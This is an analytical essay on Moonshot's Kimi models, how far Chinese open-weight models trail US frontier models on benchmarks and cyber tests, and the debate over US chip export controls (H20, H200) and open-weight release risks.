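Moonshot released the reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, on 6 November 2025. According to Thorbecke (2025), in the Bloomberg column *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?*, it ranked second to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Thorbecke also reports that the model "went viral in tech circles" and that a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures called it a turning point. Mowshowitz, however, was struck by how few users had anything to say about the model.

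Figures from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) support Mowshowitz. CAISI found that in the month after each model's release, people downloaded K2 Thinking from the model-sharing site Hugging Face a tenth as often as R1 and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of CAISI's eight tests, so better performance doesn't explain gpt-oss's lead in downloads. K2 Thinking has about eight times as many parameters as gpt-oss and is too big for most people's hardware, but so was R1. CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, from August. It was still behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at software engineering and hacking tasks.

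Epoch AI's scores show the same pattern across several companies' releases.

| Release date | Chinese open model | Score | Best US model then available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 141.8 | OpenAI o3 | 146.8 |
| 25 July 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 145.3 | xAI Grok 4 | 147.4 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | OpenAI GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |

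The Chinese scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so the last three are effectively equal. China's best open models stayed at about the same score on this index while American models moved further ahead, during months when Lambert's readers might have expected China to catch up. In Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, Lambert estimated the gap that November at four to six months or more.

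Kimi K2.5 followed in January 2026. Artificial Analysis named it the leading open-weight model, behind only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One user thought it was bigger than the DeepSeek moment, while another, who had tried it on problems without tools, said it felt a year behind. Mowshowitz pointed to WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, where K2.5 scored 46% and GPT-5.2 scored 72%. The release caused no panic. So many people used the model at first that companies hosting it ran short of computing power, but it then "settled into its slot in the rotation for many".

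Mowshowitz counts ten potential DeepSeek moments between R1 and K3. His list includes K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and four DeepSeek releases. One entry is American, GPT-5, whose lukewarm reception led some people to conclude that US progress had stalled. He thinks many of the Chinese models were good but none fundamentally changed the situation.

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, and Moonshot acknowledged that it still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 caused a much stronger reaction than K2 had. Google's shares fell 4.4% in a day, SpaceX's 3.1% and Nvidia's just over 2%, and tech stocks fell again that Friday. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began by declaring the lead "gone", mainly because K3 had come first in a public ranking for web page design and beaten Anthropic's previous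 flagship, Opus 4.8, in another for general text. Further down, it noted that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers and that stronger American models were on the way.

Mowshowitz thought the headline was wrong. An unofficial early estimate put K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models on Epoch's index. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, said K3 was roughly where he expected on the curve, but predicted that people would treat it as a DeepSeek moment.

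K3's reception fits poorly with Mowshowitz's explanation of the original panic, because K3 lacked most of the circumstances he had listed. It cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, respectively five and six times as much as K2 and the same as Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025. Many users couldn't get an answer from its overloaded servers. It came out a week after GPT-5.6 Sol, so stronger American models were already available for comparison. If shares fell because of K3, then by 2026 it took much less to cause a scare than a free viral app and a misleading cost figure. But the fall was small compared with January 2025, when Nvidia lost about 17% in a day, and share prices can move for many reasons.

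### How far behind were the Chinese models?

One way to measure how far a Chinese model trails American ones is to find the earliest American model that was at least as good. K2 Thinking scored 145.1 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so K2 Thinking was a little under seven months behind. Epoch finds that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to 14 months.

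How far Chinese models appear to trail American ones depends on when one measures. Suppose Chinese labs release a model every four months, and each matches an American model from six months earlier. The gap is six months on release day and ten months just before the next release, so anyone who checks only when a new model comes out will always see the gap at its narrowest. Chinese labs also publish models soon after finishing them, while Lambert guesses that Anthropic sometimes waits months. Comparing released models therefore understates the distance between the labs.

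After K3, Mowshowitz put the gap at four months or more, with six as his best guess. Lambert put it at three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about eight months, based mainly on the quality of K3's first stage of training. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued for the smallest gap in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", which Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes.

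These estimates differ mostly in how much weight they give public benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that K3 outscored Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had launched only 49 days earlier, but argues that such scores don't settle the question. Taken at face value, the scores imply a gap of seven weeks. Mowshowitz expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot ran every test at the model's maximum effort.

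Government tests of hacking ability support him, at least for long and difficult tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that before K3, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found the best open models four to seven months behind on narrow tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, then tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. In a separate test with 41 real browser flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. K3 was clearly an advance for open models, but it was not close to the frontier in hacking.

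Some later reports give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages are hard to interpret when both countries' models score near the top of a test. If one model gets 98% and another 95%, the gap is about 3%, but the second makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

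K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September in Artificial Analysis's rankings, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a gap of up to nine months. He blames chip restrictions and an American crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

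On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argued that the number of months matters less than what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down. Part of a Chinese model's ability comes from China's own researchers, data and chips, and part from the US, through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If the American part is large, Chinese progress would slow too. Mowshowitz had made a similar distinction in June 2025, when he suggested that DeepSeek's models might be four to eight months behind while the company was a year or more from being able to advance the frontier itself. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped K3, but that other factors also mattered a lot. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little, and that K3 is a reason to take the possibility of China leading outright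 more seriously.

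## What did Kimi K2 imply for chip export controls and the US–China race?

A Chinese company trained Kimi K2, a very good model, despite American limits on chip sales. We can't tell from K2 whether those limits slowed the company down, which matters more for policy. Mowshowitz barely touches on the subject in his K2 post. He suggests that "restrictions breed creativity" as one possible reason no American team had built such a model, and writes that American companies have no need to skimp on computing power. He argues against selling chips to China in the 17 July roundup and in later posts, but doesn't base his argument on K2.

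### The H20 reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration barred its sale to China in April 2025, then announced in mid-July, days after K2 came out, that sales could resume. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time that the H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 at training models but 20% faster at inference (running a finished model). H100 sales to China remained illegal. Nvidia still needed licences to sell the H20 but said it had been assured of getting them.

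Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months and met President Trump the week before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said instead that the decision was part of trade talks over rare earths, minerals that many industries need and that come mostly from China.

Mowshowitz called the decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China "a very large unforced error". He argued that access to computing power was America's most important advantage in AI. Every chip sold to China would add to Chinese computing power and leave one fewer for Western buyers, because Nvidia could already sell more chips in the West than it could make. He also argued that the sales would not slow China's own chip industry, which would still have almost unlimited demand at home and all the money and talent the state could give it. He concluded that the administration cared mainly about Nvidia's sales, and that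 "beating China" could not be its real aim.

He conceded that the rare-earths explanation was at least an argument, but he still thought the trade a bad one unless the minerals gave China enormous leverage, and a catastrophic one if it let Nvidia sell a new chip indefinitely. He also understood why Nvidia wanted to clear its existing stock, although he thought Western buyers or the US government could take it. The case for clearing stock soon weakened because, as Mowshowitz noted in *The Week in AI Governance*, Nvidia had reportedly ordered 300,000 more H20s from its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, by the end of July.

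### Would the sales have helped China?

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, denied that China was short of computing power. His *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move* cites estimates that Chinese data centres were using only about 30% of their capacity. But an average over all data centres can't show that AI labs had enough advanced chips, and Chinese buyers acted as though the labs needed more. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced processors reached China in the three months after Trump tightened the controls.

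Castro had a better reply on supply. He wrote that American companies weren't queuing for H20s, and that Chinese buyers wanted them only because they couldn't get anything faster. This is a good answer for chips already made, but not for new ones, because the H20 uses the same components and packaging plants as Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line, which American companies were struggling to buy.

Twenty national security and technology policy specialists made that point in a letter to Lutnick on 28 July, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025). The signatories included Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump. They said Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s that year, and expected the Chinese military to use both the chips and the models that ran on them. They also feared that one concession would encourage China,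 and other countries that need licences, to ask for more.

Huang had said the Chinese military couldn't rely on American chips because Washington might cut them off at any time. Ryan Fedasiuk replied that he and his colleagues at CSET had gone through 66,000 of the military's purchase records a few years earlier and found that it overwhelmingly used Nvidia chips. Those records predate the H20, but they make Huang's assurance hard to accept.

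The administration's main argument for selling chips to China was that it would take business from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Lutnick said the US should sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (the chips and the software built around them), as Rabello (2025) reported in *Lutnick*. According to Quartz, he thought China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, so the US had to stay a step ahead to keep it buying. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the H20 "deprecated" and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, as Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. Castro added that Nvidia expected $15 billion from China in the second half of 2025, money that would fund American research rather than go to Huawei.

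Officials in Washington disagreed about how good Huawei's chips were. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Huawei already had an equivalent to the H20. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) replied that the administration must be misleading the public either now or when it imposed the ban in April. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote in a letter that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could produce (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

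Quantity mattered at least as much. According to Epoch AI figures that Mowshowitz quotes, Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales in China don't reduce Huawei's. This part of Mowshowitz's argument is strong for 2025 but weaker for later years. Once Chinese factories can produce enough chips, Huawei will need customers, and those who have stayed with Nvidia may be harder to win over.

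Beijing, however, did not intend to let them stay. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, argued in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that exports would not stop the Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance. In August, China told its technology companies to halt H20 orders. Senior officials had found Lutnick's talk of addiction insulting, according to OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*.

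Mowshowitz went too far in dismissing the idea of a technology stack altogether. He wrote in late July that almost any model could run on almost any advanced chip, and that switching took an hour. A reader objected that replacing CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, would take years. K2 supports Mowshowitz on running a finished model, since outside developers had adapted it to other hardware within a day. But training is harder to move to different chips, and by December he himself reported, in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, that DeepSeek had repeatedly run into trouble when it tried to use Huawei's chips.

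### What K2's training shows

In August 2025, Nvidia claimed that the H20 controls "didn't slow China", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* (2025). Nvidia was promoting an article by Aaron Ginn, co-founder of the AI company Hydra Host, who pointed out that Chinese labs had kept advancing during the ban. Ginn was also an official Nvidia partner, according to *AI #129* (2025), another of Mowshowitz's roundups. K2 came out during the ban but is a poor test of it, because three months without new H20s would not stop a lab from finishing a model on chips it already had.

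K2 is more useful for judging the wider controls, which began in 2022. A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Kimi K2: 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

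DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

K2 took about 8% less computation to train than V3, which came out seven months earlier, and was better at most things. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, failed experiments and serving users, all of which a chip shortage would also affect.

Opponents of the controls can argue that restricting chips doesn't work, because Moonshot got a better model from the same computation. Supporters can argue that Moonshot used computation efficiently because it had to, and would have built an even better model with more chips. The numbers are consistent with both arguments. Moonshot's efficiency doesn't prove that it was short of chips, since every lab wants to save money. It also doesn't remove the American advantage, because Moonshot published its methods and American labs could combine them with far more computing power.

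Lambert, in his Interconnects essay on K2, took a position between the two. He thought the restrictions would "certainly slow" Chinese companies but not stop them entirely. Epoch AI reached a similar view, expecting Chinese hardware to stay at least a generation behind, which would make training frontier models more expensive but not impossible.

Deciding between the accounts would take evidence of what Chinese labs do when their chip supply changes. If they trained much larger models or ran many more experiments soon after a big delivery of chips, the controls had been holding them back. If supply fell for a couple of years and progress continued at the same rate, the controls were failing. Figures on the labs' spending on experiments would also help, but the labs rarely publish them.

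The indirect evidence since K2 favours the view that the controls limit Chinese labs. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 paper that it could have built a more capable model with more computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Chinese labs talk about the constraint "all the time". Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Lambert joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class machines to work with. When Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, it had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone. Ahmed also partly attributed the widening gap he warned of that November to chip restrictions.

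### A share of the revenue, then a better chip

In August 2025, the administration agreed to license sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15% of the revenue. Mowshowitz called this unconstitutional in *AI #129*, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Supreme Court unanimously read that as a complete ban in 1998. He also quoted the economist Adam Ozimek, who asked how a tax could reduce a threat to national security. But Mowshowitz thought Pottinger was exaggerating when he warned that people might remember the H20 decision as the moment America surrendered its technological advantage.

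In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Mowshowitz relied on an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimated that China could not make a better chip before the end of 2027. With H200s, Chinese labs could build training supercomputers for about 50% more than American labs pay using Blackwell chips. Running models would cost them two to six times as much. China would still be at a disadvantage, but Mowshowitz worried that its plentiful electricity would let it make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

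The outcome therefore depended on how many H200s Nvidia sold, and the announcement gave no number. Nvidia's shares rose about 1.3% but soon lost half the gain. Mowshowitz suggested that investors might expect strict limits on sales, a Chinese refusal to buy, or little extra profit because Nvidia could already sell all its chips. He found almost no good case for the sales, since he considered the 25% trivial next to the chips' strategic value.

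One reader argued that trade gives the US and China a reason to stay at peace, and that the American embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor showed how economic pressure can lead to war. Mowshowitz hadn't considered this, and his arguments about relative computing power don't rebut it, because a larger American lead could itself make conflict more likely.

The argument returned with K3 in July 2026. In his post on K3, Mowshowitz complained that some people respond to every strong Chinese model by proposing to sell China more chips, which he called "actively suicidal". The reasoning is odd, because Chinese labs can do more with each extra chip as they improve. It makes sense only if the controls barely affect them, and K2 isn't enough evidence of that.

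### The race as an argument against caution

American companies and politicians often say that safety rules would make the US lose the AI race to China. After the H20 decision, Mowshowitz could easily point out that the people making this argument had mostly said nothing against selling China the chips. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, publicly challenged eleven trade associations and policy groups to oppose the sales if they believed what they had said about regulation.

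Mowshowitz judged the administration's policies separately from its talk of a race. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he welcomed the plan published that July, including its proposals to verify where exported chips end up and to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. A week later he attacked the administration's race rhetoric, arguing that it pushed China to race harder and left out the possibility of cooperation. He thought the two governments should prepare for a deal on dangerous AI in case they later wanted one, and cited work at the research institute RAND on how each could check the other's compliance.

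His support for export controls is in some tension with this, since China could easily see the controls as part of the race. He thinks they serve both national security and human survival. They could do both if an American slowdown would also slow China, which tilmanr and Schaeffer think is possible.

K2 became part of this debate within hours of its release, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's own open-weight model, which it had planned to launch the following week. He said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Many people assumed that OpenAI did not want K2 to overshadow its model, but someone at OpenAI told Lambert that this was very likely untrue.

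Mowshowitz believed that OpenAI had delayed its model, gpt-oss, for safety. He argued that OpenAI had little reason to invent this excuse, because much of the government and the technology industry looked down on companies that delayed a product for safety. That is a fair point, but admitting that a Chinese start-up had beaten its model would have hurt OpenAI's reputation more. OpenAI released gpt-oss less than four weeks later, which was long enough for extra tests or some improvements.

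The delay also raises a harder question for Mowshowitz's side about how much one company's caution achieves when others publish anyway. Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said that if Chinese firms kept releasing open models close to the American frontier, advanced capabilities would spread "no matter what the US does" (WorldECR, 2025). But this applies only to abilities the Chinese models already have, and a more capable American open model would add new ones.

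### Weights that nobody can recall

If criminals misuse a hosted model, the company can change it or block them, but it can do neither once it has published the weights, and anyone with the skill can train the safeguards away. Mowshowitz considered this a special danger of open models, even though he thought OpenAI's would probably be harmless. But Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that same week for spreading models slightly behind the frontier, which he thought would mainly help people defend themselves. Mowshowitz doubted that defence would have the advantage in every field, particularly biology, and noted that nobody could reverse the decision if Buterin was wrong.

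He didn't apply any of this to K2, and his post on the model doesn't discuss misuse, although Moonshot had published weights that were among the best available. A year later he devoted a section to the risks of K3. Users had reported that it had no safeguards against misuse in biology or hacking. He thought there was about a 10% chance that people would regret its release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a serious mistake. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

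Mowshowitz was more worried about what would follow. He considered Anthropic's Mythos uniquely dangerous because it could carry out cyberattacks autonomously and at scale, and he expected an open model to match it by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government intervened. He thought the government would intervene once it understood the danger. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, was surprised that it hadn't already.

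### Should the US restrict Chinese models?

In July 2025, Mowshowitz was only mildly worried about Americans using Chinese models. The Action Plan encouraged small businesses to adopt open models, and he thought this might lead them to Kimi or DeepSeek when closed American models would serve most of them better.

After K3, Axios reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. Officials had also discussed an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach. Opponents within the administration had stopped both plans.

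Mowshowitz was "absolutely not in favor" of a ban. He thought the hosting order would amount to a ban for cloud companies and would send their customers to competitors without achieving anything. It would also do little about misuse, because an attacker can download the weights and ignore American law. He was willing to consider narrower measures, such as treating Chinese models as a supply-chain risk and keeping them out of critical infrastructure. Ball, who also opposed a ban, predicted that agencies would issue enough warnings about possible backdoors to scare off banks and other regulated companies.

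According to the market research firm IDC (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models and asked the government to distinguish legitimate distillation from theft. IDC also mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for limits on open models made through unauthorised distillation. Mowshowitz had written that the two companies were not behind the proposed ban. Both accounts could be right, since a limit on copied models would leave other Chinese models legal.
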